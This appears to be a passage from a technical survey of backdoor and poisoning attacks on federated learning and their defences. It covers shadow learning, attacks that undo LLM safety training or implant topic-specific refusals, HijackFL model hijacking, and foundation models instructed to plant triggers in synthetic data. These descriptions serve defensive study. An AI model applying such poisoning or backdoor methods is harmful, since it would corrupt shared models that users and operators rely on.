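Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (EMNIST). Each malicious client had ten images of 7s with a small black square in the corner, labelled as 1s. With 3% of clients malicious, the attack success rate (ASR) eventually approached 100% under every defence they compared with shadow learning: norm clipping, added noise, RFA and two versions of a filter called SPECTRE. The same happened on CIFAR-10, while the ASR reached about 85% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on Tiny-ImageNet, two photo datasets with more classes. Shadow learning kept the ASR at 3% or below on all four datasets.

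The paper reports that these runs lasted 12,000 rounds, but it reports 1,200 for its main digit test, which seems to use the same long-term setting. If one of these numbers is a misprint, the speed of leakage is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Later attacks also succeeded against filters that partly worked. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes one that planted backdoors gradually over 300 rounds, even though the defences sometimes excluded every malicious update in a round. In *DOPA*, a single client's backdoor kept an attack success rate near 100% for 2,000 rounds against RFA and FoolsGold. A defence that holds for the 300 attack rounds in Dao and colleagues' benchmark could therefore fail later.

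### Why the server cannot simply stop early

A model may learn its main task before it learns a backdoor. With 3% of clients malicious, Wang and colleagues' digit classifier reached 99% accuracy while the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was still at most 1%. Stopping training at that point would give an accurate model with almost no backdoor.

When 25% of clients were malicious, the model instead learned the backdoor faster than the main task. Early stopping therefore works only when few clients are malicious, and how few depends on the difficulty of the main task. It is also unsuitable for a long-lived system, which must keep training as its data change.

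Shadow learning gets around this with two models, one that never stops training and another that stops early, after a filter has removed most of the malicious clients.

### How the filter finds poisoned data

The filter works on representations, the lists of numbers a network computes just before its final layer. Poisoned images carry the target label, but their representations usually centre on a different point from those of genuine examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) used this difference to detect them. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the two centres differ by Δ, the covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together, gains a term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. This term increases the variation along the line between the centres, so a defender can find the direction of greatest variation and remove the examples furthest out along it.

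Searching for poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variance fails if ordinary variation is larger than the variation the poison causes. Suppose the representations have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 0.5 in direction B, and 15% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 3 along B. The variance is 100 along A but only about 1.4 along B, so the defender would search along A and miss the poison.

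*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with robust covariance estimation, which estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data even though some of the data are poisoned. It then whitens the data, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. In the example, the overall variance becomes 1 along A and about 5.6 along B, and the poison lies six standard deviations from the clean centre. An ordinary covariance estimate includes the poison, so whitening with it would make the overall variance equal in every direction, including B, and hide the poison.

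SPECTRE needs individual examples, which a federated server does not have. Wang and colleagues instead ask each client for the average representation of its examples with the target label. The server whitens these averages and scores each client by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions that still have unusually high variance. It then excludes about 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of malicious clients. With 50 clients, it excludes about 11 if that maximum is 15% and about 33 if it is 45%. In the second case, on average at least a third of the excluded clients are honest.

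### Two models and a rule for choosing between them

1. In every round, the server trains the main model, called the backbone, on updates from all selected clients. The backbone eventually learns the backdoor.
2. Once the backbone's accuracy on the target label has settled, clients send their average representations and the server uses them to set up the filter.
3. The server starts a second model, the shadow model, from random weights and trains it only on clients that pass the filter.
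4. The server stops training the shadow model when its accuracy on the target label changes by less than 0.05% between rounds.
5. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later changes by more than 2% between rounds, the server assumes that the data have shifted, discards the shadow model and returns to step 2.

When the system is in use, the backbone classifies each input first. Its answer is final unless it is the target label, in which case the shadow model classifies the input again and its answer replaces the backbone's.

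Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the system to classify stop signs with a small white square as yield signs. The backbone outputs "yield", but because that is the target label, the shadow model makes the final decision. If the shadow model has not learned the backdoor, it outputs "stop". Using the shadow model only when the backbone outputs the target label is enough, because the attacker gains nothing from any other output.

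This design also reduces the harm to honest clients with unusual data. In the edge-case experiments, there was only one model, and Krum kept images of unfamiliar planes out of its training. With shadow learning, the backbone still learns from every client, and the filter affects only the shadow model's predictions.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that the filter works under idealised conditions. Clean and poisoned representations must each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), and the poisoned ones must vary less than the clean ones. The two centres must also be far enough apart. If ρ is the distance between them after whitening, α the share of malicious clients and ξ a limit on how much the poisoned representations vary, the condition is

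ρ ≥ cₘ · √(log(1/α) + ξ)

With enough clients per round, the filter has a 9/10 probability of reducing the malicious share from α to at most cₘαᵐ, where m can be any positive whole number and the constant cₘ depends on m. For m = 3, a share of 10% would fall to at most 0.1% times c₃.

A second result shows that early stopping prevents a two-layer network from learning the backdoor if the data form well-separated clusters, the trigger is small compared with the gaps between them, and the malicious share α is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes. For ten digits, the limit is 2.8%. The filter therefore has to bring the malicious share below this limit before early stopping can prevent the network from learning the backdoor from the remaining malicious data.

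The theorem is more useful for explaining the design than for predicting its performance. It requires on the order of d²/α³ clients per round, where d is the number of dimensions and α is the fraction of clients that are malicious. With 32 dimensions, as in the SPECTRE comparisons, and 15% malicious clients, that is about 300,000 clients per round, but the experiments used 50. A failure probability of one in ten is also high for a system that sets up a new filter after every shift.

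The attacker can try to violate the separation condition by making poisoned representations resemble clean ones. Wang and colleagues tested such an attack on digits, and the attack success rate stayed at about 7% or below even when 45% of clients were malicious.

### Results with similar clients

The table compares shadow learning with the best of the five other defences in each test. All clients had similar data, which did not change over time.

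| Malicious clients | Digits, best other defence | Digits, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, best other defence | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 100% | 3.1% | 89.3% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 100% | 5.0% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Main-task accuracy on the digits stayed above 99.5%. Protection was weaker on harder tasks, where the model must train longer before it can stop. On CIFAR-100, the ASR rose from 7.7% with 15% of clients malicious to 22.5% with 45%. Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME all allowed an ASR above 80% there.

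The table somewhat exaggerates shadow learning's advantage, because the other defences trained for the whole run. When Wang and colleagues combined SPECTRE with early stopping but no backbone, it also achieved high accuracy and a low ASR on the digits, though its results were not as good as shadow learning's. The backbone matters more when the data change.

### When the data change

In the drift test, clients' data changed every 400 rounds and 15% of clients were malicious. After the first change, each client had one image instead of ten for each of the digits 2 to 5. Shadow learning reached 99.7% accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.0%. The alternatives without a backbone had to relearn all the digits from scratch, and the scarce digits took longer, which gave the backdoor more time to develop.

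Shadow learning did much worse when honest examples of the target digit became rare. Each honest client's images of the digit 1 fell from ten to five and then to one, while attackers kept their ten poisoned images. Poisoned images made up 26% of everything labelled 1 after the first drop and 64% after the second, and the ASR rose to 14.7% and then 74.6%. Stopping the shadow model earlier reduced the ASR to 4.2% and 33.8%, but lowered accuracy by about one point.

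Wang and colleagues say that malicious clients' data rarely stay fixed in practice. But attackers choose their own data, so they could keep using the same poisoned data and wait for honest examples to become scarce. A newly added class could be vulnerable from the start if few honest clients have examples of it.

Gradual change could also go unnoticed, because the retraining rule compares only consecutive rounds. A drop of 0.1 points per round in accuracy on the target label would add up to 10 points over 100 rounds without triggering retraining.

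### When clients differ

Wang and colleagues also tested the digits as originally written, with different writers' digits at different clients. They compared three versions of the defence, which differ in what clients send for the filter to use.

| What each client sends | ASR, 15% malicious | ASR, 45% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A representation of every example with the target label | 1.1% | 5.3% |
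| One average for the target label | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| One average over all its examples | 57.2% | 73.6% |

An overall average depends mostly on which digits a client has, so ten poisoned images barely stand out among a hundred. When clients had similar data, the same version kept the ASR at 2.2% with 15% of clients malicious. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of each client's images that came from only four randomly chosen digits. The ASR was 9.7% at a 40% share and 67.6% at 100%.

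Averaging within the target label removes differences in how often each digit occurs, but domain skew would remain. Honest clients can therefore still be outliers, a problem for the filter that Ye, Li and colleagues describe in *Breaking the Illusion* (2025). *Buffer is All You Need* (2025) suggests a possible way to distinguish these clients from attackers, because differences among honest clients spread representations in all directions, whereas a backdoor moves them in one direction.

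### What the defence costs

Each detected shift requires a new shadow model trained from scratch, so clients have to train two models for a while. Until the new shadow model is ready, the operator must rely on either the old one, which has not learned the changed data, or the backdoored backbone.

In addition to updates, clients send representations and their accuracy on the target label. In the most accurate version, they send a representation of each relevant example, which reveals more about their private data. The server also has to trust what it receives, as with SacFL. Wang and colleagues assume that malicious clients alter only their data and otherwise follow the protocol, which trusted hardware could enforce.

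The tested version does not work with secure aggregation because the server has to know which update came from which client. Wang and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods could adapt it. They also tested adding noise to everything clients send. With 15% malicious clients, a moderate amount left accuracy at 99.4% and the attack success rate at 0.3%, but the largest amount reduced accuracy to 87%.

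The basic method requires the server to know which label the attacker wants. If the server has only a list of candidates, it starts one shadow model for each. It then measures the gap between the scores of excluded and accepted clients for each label and continues only with the labels that have the largest gaps, since the true target usually has the largest. Wang and colleagues report that protection weakens gradually as the list grows. If the server knew nothing about the target, it would have to start with 200 shadow models on Tiny-ImageNet, one for each class.

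The filter needs an upper limit on the share of participants that are malicious, and the experiments set this limit to the true share. Attackers can also take part more often in the rounds when filtering takes place. In one test, they did this during the 30 rounds of filtering while averaging 30% of participants over all 150 rounds. The attack success rate stayed below 5% when their share in the filtering rounds was under 40%, then rose as the share approached 60%. At higher shares it fell again, because too few attackers remained for the other rounds.

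### Evidence since 2022

No later study seems to have retested or extended shadow learning, so the newer evidence concerns its parts. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested one of these, SPECTRE, outside federated learning against an attack that hides a backdoor in a small synthetic training set. SPECTRE detected the poisoned examples in some cases, including a test with house numbers, but could not separate them from clean ones on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against that attack.

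*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested federated defences against attackers who know everything about the defence and adapt to it. One or two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break most defences. Multi-metrics failed only once there were four, and with eight the attack success rate was close to 100% against every defence. The paper also criticises combined defences whose parts are of the same type, since one attack can get past them all. Shadow learning combines two different types, a filter and early stopping, but they depend on each other. If an attacker defeated the filter, early stopping would face the full share of malicious clients, and on its own it already failed at 25%.

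Outside federated learning, *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) presents a backdoor defence for models that must learn new tasks from possibly poisoned data while retaining old ones. The defender receives each task's training data, but a federated server never does.

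## Clients that train or use the shared model for a harmful task

The attackers described so far wanted the shared model to do its agreed task wrongly. A client may instead want the model to do a different task, such as answering dangerous requests. The client's training can then be technically faultless, and the server has to infer from the update alone what the client is teaching the model. Some clients misuse the model without changing their updates at all, which leaves the server with even less evidence.

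### Teaching a language model to break its safety rules

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and answers. Honest clients train on helpful answers to ordinary requests and, in some cases, refusals of dangerous ones. Malicious clients train on dangerous requests paired with answers that comply. They can take these pairs from public safety datasets or generate them with another language model. They otherwise follow the protocol exactly.

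The attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. Anyone who asks the finished model a dangerous question may get an answer.

In the main experiments, ten clients, three of them malicious, trained an adapter for Llama2-7B. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. Another language model, MD-Judge, then classified the trained model's answers to dangerous requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe answers for two sets of honest conversations, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, and two sources of malicious data.

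| | LMSYS, public data | LMSYS, generated data | WildChat, public data | WildChat, generated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attackers | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Plain averaging | 26.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Best of six robust rules | 27.9% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Repair with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Repair with data from another model | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 72.5% |
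| Repair with data from the model itself | 72.9% | 72.7% | 57.7% | 62.1% |

The robust rules, which included Krum, FoolsGold and the median, recovered very little. The abstract reports a gain of at most 4%, but the tables show gains of up to 5.4 points on this measure and up to 15 points on a simpler one that checks answers for set phrases. Helpfulness scores on ordinary requests fell only slightly, so an operator would have to test dangerous requests to notice the attack.

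The first row is low because Llama2-7B is a base model that had not yet learned to refuse. The experiment therefore measures how well attackers prevent a model from becoming safe, more than how well they undo existing safety training. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on existing safety training, starting from chat models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of dangerous requests. With three malicious clients among 15, Phi-3.5-Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 83.5%.

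### When the updates look honest

According to Ye and colleagues, the filters fail because honest and malicious clients both teach the model to follow the instruction and answer in detail instead of refusing, so their updates change the weights in similar directions. In a test with six honest and four malicious clients, the updates did not fall into separate groups by similarity, and Krum excluded two honest clients.

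Whether this holds depends on what the honest clients train on. Li, Ngai and colleagues gave their 12 honest clients medical exam questions, maths problems, or half of each. Of the defences, DnC looks for outliers along the direction in which updates vary most, and ClippedClustering shortens long updates before grouping them. The table shows how often the resulting model gave a harmful answer.

| Honest clients' data | Plain averaging | DnC | ClippedClustering |
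| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Maths | 49.5% | 85.5% | 3.0% |
| Half medicine, half maths | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering could pick out the attackers when every honest client trained the model on the same narrow subject. When the honest clients trained it on two subjects, the difference between the subjects hid the attack, as domain skew did for the digit classifiers. Adding a second harmless task to a federated system may therefore disable a filter that worked well with one. However, this result comes from a single model, and DnC failed even when the honest clients trained only on maths, so variety among honest clients is not the only factor.

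A classifier trained to recognise malicious updates does better than an outlier filter. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated Ye and colleagues' attack on two newer models. Before federated training began, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, using only the weights of the adapter's first layer. The server then reduced the influence of clients that the classifier flagged. The table shows the share of safe answers when the training data were LMSYS conversations and public malicious data, and 30% of clients were malicious.

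| | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attackers | 75.8% | 96.2% |
| Plain averaging | 14.8% | 44.2% |
| Best of seven older defences | 20.6% | 67.1% |
| Classifier applied to the submitted update | 66.0% | 56.7% |
| Classifier applied to a separate adapter | 77.1% | 96.9% |

These results contradict the claim that honest and malicious updates are indistinguishable. The two kinds of update differ in particular directions, which a comparison of whole updates misses.

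In the version with the best results, each client trains a second adapter that the server uses only for the check, because the classifier becomes less reliable as the main model changes. A client that controls its own software could train this adapter on harmless data and still submit a harmful update, much as a client could deceive SacFL with a harmless encoder. This version is therefore less secure than it appears from its results. The version that checks the submitted update avoids this problem, but on Qwen it did worse than the best older defence.

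The classifier was also trained on different examples from the same malicious datasets that the test attackers used. It may have learned to recognise those datasets and could miss a new kind of harmful data. Tao and colleagues add that it needs retraining for each model and that all clients must start from the same random adapter weights as the classifier's training examples.

New tasks make a fixed classifier even less reliable. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on four safety topics in sequence, with three malicious clients among ten. With Tao and colleagues' separate-adapter check, the average share of safe answers after each successive topic was 48%, 95%, 83% and 95%. Safe-FCL, which updates its classifier for each topic while preserving what it learned before, averaged 92%, 97%, 88% and 96%. The final difference is under one point, so the main benefit is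 steadier protection during training.

Safe-FCL also treats unusual updates more carefully than the filters do. For each part of the adapter, the server multiplies a client's contribution by

g = exp[−λ(1 − s)D]

D measures how far this part of the update departs from past behaviour, s is the client's safety score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strictness. With λ = 1 and D = 2, a client with a perfect safety score keeps its full contribution, while one with a score of 0.5 keeps 37%. Ma and colleagues chose this form because a departure from past behaviour need not be malicious. An honest client with a new task therefore isn't penalised if its score is right, but the score again comes from a classifier trained on labelled malicious updates, so someone has to decide what harmful training on the new task would look like and produce examples of it.

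*FedGraph* (2026) defends against backdoors in language models, including trigger words that make a model comply with dangerous requests. It uses a graph of clients to aggregate updates. The overhead of the graph operations grows with the square of the number of clients, and the paper estimates it at 30% to 40% for 1,000 clients.

### Repairing the model or cleaning the data

Ye and colleagues propose repairing the combined model and leaving the updates unchanged. After the last round, the server trains this model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair dangerous requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the damaged model.

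As the first table shows, examples from another model worked best and made the attacked models safer than those trained without attackers. The repair had a similar effect when there was no attack, raising the share of safe answers on WildChat from 43% to 75%. It is thus ordinary safety training, which the server can apply without identifying attackers or detecting an attack. It also works with secure aggregation, because it needs only the combined model.

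Repairing the model with safety training can reduce its accuracy. Li, Ngai and colleagues let three malicious clients take part in only the first rounds of a medical training run, and the damage persisted through the later honest rounds. Safety training at the end brought harmful answers below 10%, but one model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, lost up to 3 points on medical questions and 20 points on maths. Malicious clients could damage the model again after each repair, so a federation that keeps training would face this loss repeatedly.

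Honest clients can cause the same damage by accident. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers people who do not realise that abuse or dangerous instructions in their private messages affect training. As a defence, each client's device runs a small classifier trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, a much larger safety model. When the classifier flags a request, the software trains the shared model to prefer a refusal over the original answer.

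A test of the defence used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and training data that was about 40% harmful examples. Training without the classifier raised the share of direct dangerous requests that the model answered from 10.8% to 30.8%. The defence reduced this share to 14.0%, whereas deleting the flagged examples reduced it only to 25.6%. With the defence, the model still agreed to 94% of harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. Its truthfulness score recovered less, from 33.9% to 38.9%, compared with 45.8% after training on clean data.

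Testing a model only with direct requests can overstate its safety. An automated attack that kept rephrasing the requests succeeded 67% of the time against the original model and 61% against the defended one. The defence also assumes cooperative clients, since a malicious client could turn the classifier off.

### Teaching the model to refuse

A client can also do harm by making the model too cautious. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) had malicious clients teach Llama2-7B to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group. The targets were the Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers. With one malicious client among ten, the model refused 59% of such questions on average. With two malicious clients, it refused 95% of questions about the Democratic Party.

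Four defences, including Multi-Krum and AlignIns, reduced the 95% only to between 91% and 94%. The malicious updates were closer to the previous global model than the honest ones, so a filter that removes distant updates would be more likely to remove honest clients than malicious ones. The same paper reports that these defences did stop attacks that made the model comply with dangerous requests. This does not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues' results, because the honest clients in this paper all used data from one source, and filters had also worked on medical questions under that condition.

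Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals need only small updates because a safety-trained model already knows how to refuse. They measure the change in the model's answers as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Raising the probability of a refusal from p to α costs at least

α · ln(α/p) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

Teaching the model a new kind of answer moves it a distance given by the same expression, with p as that answer's initial probability, plus an extra amount for changing the wording within that kind of answer. The paper concludes that refusal requires a smaller distance whenever this extra amount is above zero, but that does not follow. Suppose the attacker wants the taught behaviour to appear half of the time, whichever behaviour it is. If the model already gives the new kind of answer half of the time but refuses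 only 0.1% of the time, the new answer requires only the extra amount, which may be tiny, while refusal requires a distance of about 2.8. The argument does hold if refusal is initially at least as likely as the new answer, and the measured distances support the conclusion for the attacks in the experiment.

A standard safety test would miss this attack because the attacked model still gave safe answers to 92.5% of dangerous requests, compared with 95% without attackers. To detect the attack, a tester would have to ask the same harmless question about different groups and compare how often the model refuses, which requires guessing the target.

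### Using the shared model for a foreign task

All these clients leave some trace in their updates. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents HijackFL, an attack that leaves no trace there because the client trains honestly on the agreed task and only afterwards makes the finished image classifier perform a different one.

*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) introduced model hijacking for models trained in one place. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a hidden second task. A photo classifier learned to read handwritten digits with 99% success and lost only 0.5% accuracy on photos. According to the paper, the model's owner may get the blame for an illegal or unethical task, and the attacker saves the cost of training and running a model.

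This approach failed in a federation. Li, Wu and colleagues tried four versions of it, and the final models performed the foreign task with only 5% to 22% success, because later honest updates removed what the attacker had added. HijackFL therefore changes the inputs and leaves the model as it is:

1. The client takes part normally and keeps a copy of the shared model late in training.
2. It feeds images from the foreign task to this copy and counts which known classes the model assigns them to. It matches each foreign class to a known class that the model already tends to choose, and reserves one known class to mean "no match".
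3. For each foreign class, it computes an overlay, a pattern to blend into the image. The overlay makes images of that class resemble the matched class in the model's internal features, and pushes all other foreign images towards the reserved class.
4. To classify a new image, it submits the image once with each overlay, looks for the strongest match and translates the answer back.

Suppose the attacker has matched handwritten 3s to frogs and 7s to ships. The model classifies a 3 with the overlay for 3s as "frog" and a 3 with the overlay for 7s as the reserved class. The attacker therefore concludes that the digit is a 3, even though the model has never learned anything about digits.

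The federation had 50 clients, and the attacker computed the overlays in round 150 of 200. The table shows the final model's accuracy on the foreign task for two of the three networks tested. Guessing would be about 10% accurate.

| Agreed task | Foreign task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photos, 10 classes | Handwritten digits | 92.8% | 59.0% |
| Photos, 10 classes | Traffic signs | 75.5% | 50.6% |
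| Photos, 100 classes | Handwritten digits | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Photos, 100 classes | Traffic signs | 67.3% | 58.1% |

When the attacker skipped the matching step and paired traffic signs with the ten photo classes in a fixed order, success with ResNet-18 fell from 75% to 44%. Overlays computed earlier in training also worked less well, because the model kept changing afterwards.

The client sends the same update as an honest participant with the same data, so inspecting updates cannot reveal the attack. The client does not need to influence the training, because the attack relies on having a copy of the model, which every member of the federation receives.

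The practical danger is harder to judge. The attacker had up to 60,000 labelled digits, enough to train a better digit reader on an ordinary computer, so the attack would save little computing. The foreign task must also have fewer classes than the agreed one. The risk of blame is more plausible, particularly if a publicly hosted model performs a task its owner has forbidden. With a general-purpose language model, overlays may be unnecessary, because a user can often request a new task in plain words.

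Detection has to happen when someone uses the model. Li, Wu and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. One compares the queries in a group and raises an alarm if a single query's features are far from the rest, as happens when only one overlay fits. It reduced the attack to chance level in all four task pairs, but it assumes that all versions of an image arrive together, and an attacker could spread them out among ordinary queries.

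The other defence, Feature Squeezing, simplifies each image and rejects it if the model's output changes too much. With a strict threshold, the attack's success rate on digits with ResNet-18 fell from 93% to 12%, but accuracy on the agreed photos fell from 88% to 57%. With a lenient threshold, photo accuracy was 86%, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

### Who decides what is harmful

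A server can compute how far an update lies from the others, but that distance is a poor guide to whether the task behind the update is harmful. In the refusal attack, the malicious updates were less unusual than honest ones. Whether a task is harmful depends on a rule about what the model may do. A company may want its assistant to decline financial advice, for example, but the same behaviour would be censorship if a single client had imposed it on everyone else.

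Even a rule that everyone accepts is hard to apply. On the same WildChat model, trained without attackers, MD-Judge rated 43% of answers safe, while the check for set phrases passed 79%. Zhu and colleagues count a developer debugging vulnerable code among the innocent sources of harmful training data, but a federation of security firms might consider such debugging the purpose of its model. Their classifier's definition of harm comes from Llama Guard 3, which follows a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. A federation that installs such a classifier adopts outsiders' judgement of what is harmful, unless it retrains the classifier on its own rules.

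**Checks on behaviour** are the only approach here with substantial experimental support. They can reveal that a model complies with dangerous requests, and safety training can then correct it, whoever caused the problem. However, they find only what the testers thought to ask about. Testing the finished model also cannot detect HijackFL, because honest training would have produced the same model.

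**A declared task list** would state in advance which tasks members may train and use the model for. It would settle, at least formally, who decides this, and give the organiser grounds to exclude a member. None of these experiments tests such a list, and it would not have stopped their attackers. Ye and colleagues' malicious clients could truthfully declare instruction tuning, and the HijackFL client does train on the agreed task. The organiser would therefore also need some way to verify what clients do. To check training, an auditor could examine samples of a client's data, but this would give up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

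**Limits on access** directly restrict use of the model. HijackFL submits each image nine or ten times in these experiments, so classifying 9,000 digits takes 81,000 queries. A quota would make this slower and more expensive, but the experiments do not test quotas or any other limit on who may use the model. A quota also applies only to a hosted service, while a client in ordinary federated learning has its own copy of the model and can query it unnoticed. To control that use, the organiser would have to run the client's training in protected hardware that does not release the model, or keep part of the model on the server.

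## A compromised foundation model that supplies poisoned synthetic data

A backdoor can spread through a federation of honest clients if the server trains the model on data from a compromised source. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied a server that uses a foundation model to generate synthetic training examples, some of which carry a trigger and a false label. The attacker acts once, before training begins, and the server then passes the backdoor to every client through its own procedure.

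### What the server does with synthetic data

A server often needs its own data to give clients a better starting model or to combine models with different architectures. It can't average the weights of such models, but it can combine them through distillation, which needs a shared dataset. If no suitable public dataset exists, a foundation model can generate one that resembles the clients' private data.

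In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote news articles and DALL-E produced images. The system works as follows:

1. The server asks the foundation model for 10,000 labelled examples, divided equally among the classes.
2. It trains a starting model on them and sends it to the clients. If the clients use several architectures, it trains one starting model for each.
3. In each of 50 rounds, the selected clients train on their own data and return their models.
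4. The server averages the models that share an architecture.
5. It then trains each averaged model to imitate the clients' combined answers on the synthetic examples, and sends the result back to the clients.

The foundation model takes part only in step 1, but the server uses the model's synthetic examples in step 2 and again in step 5 of every round. Step 5 also requires the server to run each client's model separately, so the system would not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

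Two earlier papers tested simpler versions of this attack. In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the server used the poisoned examples only to train the starting model. In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023), the clients received the synthetic dataset and exchanged their predictions on it instead of model weights.

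### How the poison reaches every client

The attacker adds instructions to the server's queries, telling the foundation model to put a trigger and a false label on some of the examples it generates. Language models can pick up a task from instructions and a few examples in a query, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain anything.

In the main tests, 20% of the examples in every class except the target carried the trigger and the target's label. For CIFAR-10, the target class was airplanes, and the poisoned examples were 200 images in each of the other nine classes, or 1,800 of the 10,000 images.

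The starting model learns the backdoor from these images before any client has done anything. The clients' clean data then weaken it, and distillation strengthens it again. For each synthetic example x with label y, the server minimises

α · CE(G(x), y) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(G(x), ḡ(x))

- **G(x)** is the output of the averaged model, which the server is training.
- **CE**, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the label y a low probability. On a poisoned example, y is the attacker's label, so this term teaches the backdoor directly.
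- **KL** measures how far the model's output is from ḡ(x), the average output of the clients' models. Clients that started from the poisoned model also tend to give the attacker's label, so this term passes on the backdoor too.
- **α** sets the balance. Li and colleagues used 0.2, which gives the clients' answers four times the weight of the label.
- **τ**, the temperature, makes both outputs less extreme before the comparison. They set it to 1, which has no effect.

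For example, a picture of a ship might carry the trigger and the label "airplane". As this loss is usually computed, the ideal output is a weighted average, 20% from the label and 80% from the clients' prediction. If the clients' models give "airplane" a probability of 90%, the ideal probability for "airplane" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92%.

If the clients' models had no backdoor and gave "airplane" a probability of 1%, the ideal would be 20.8%, and the model would still predict "ship". But the clients start the next round from that model, so if their own training changed nothing and distillation always reached the ideal, the probability would rise to 36.6%, 49.3% and 59.4% over the next three rounds. In practice, the server takes only a few training steps per round and training on the clients' clean data counteracts the backdoor, so the probability should rise much more slowly.

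In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) measured how well a clean teacher keeps a student from learning a backdoor from poisoned data. Their experiments, which did not use federated learning, added ordinary triggers and false labels to a distillation dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% when the student learned only from the labels and almost zero when it learned only from the clean teacher.

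### Comparison with an attack by a client

The table shows the ASR on images when all clients used the same architecture. In the larger federations, the server picked 10% of clients per round for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. In the smaller ones, every client took part in every round.

| Data | Clients | Mix of classes across clients | No attack | Attack by a client | Poisoned synthetic data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
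| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Similar | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | Different | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Similar | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Different | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | Similar | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | Different | 0.5% | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | Similar | 0.3% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | Different | 0.4% | 19.6% | 83.4% |

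The poisoned data lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The attack also worked when clients had different model architectures, with an attack success rate of at least 85%, and on news articles, where the rate was between 71% and 79%.

The gap between the last two columns probably overstates the difference between the routes. The client attack seems to have used only one malicious client. With ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round, it would join about five of the 50 rounds. It enlarged its updates roughly threefold, but would have needed a tenfold increase to cancel out averaging with nine others.

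The comparison in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks* was even weaker. The shared dataset contained triggered examples with correct labels, which were meant to help the client's backdoor spread but probably trained the models to ignore the trigger. On film reviews with 50 clients, the ASR was 0.2%, compared with 38.2% without any attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues left out such examples. When all ten clients took part in every round, one malicious client achieved an attack success rate of 98.5% to 100% on text, as high as with poisoned synthetic data. The main advantage of poisoning the synthetic data is therefore that the attack doesn't depend on how often the server picks a malicious client, which matters most in large federations.

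The attack can also fail. In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks*, its ASR on news articles was only 20% when five clients had different mixtures of topics and different architectures. An attack launched by a client reached 42% in the same setting.

### Why filters on client updates find nothing

Li and colleagues tested six robust aggregation rules, including norm clipping, clipping with noise, Krum and ClippedClustering. With 100 clients holding similar CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate stayed between 95.5% and 96.4%, almost the same as without a defence.

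These rules identify clients that differ from the rest. Here all clients start from the same backdoored model and train on clean data, so the attack doesn't make any of them stand out. Every client's model has the backdoor, including the one whose update Krum keeps. When ten clients had different mixtures of CIFAR-10 classes, Krum reduced accuracy by 44 points and left an ASR of 84%.

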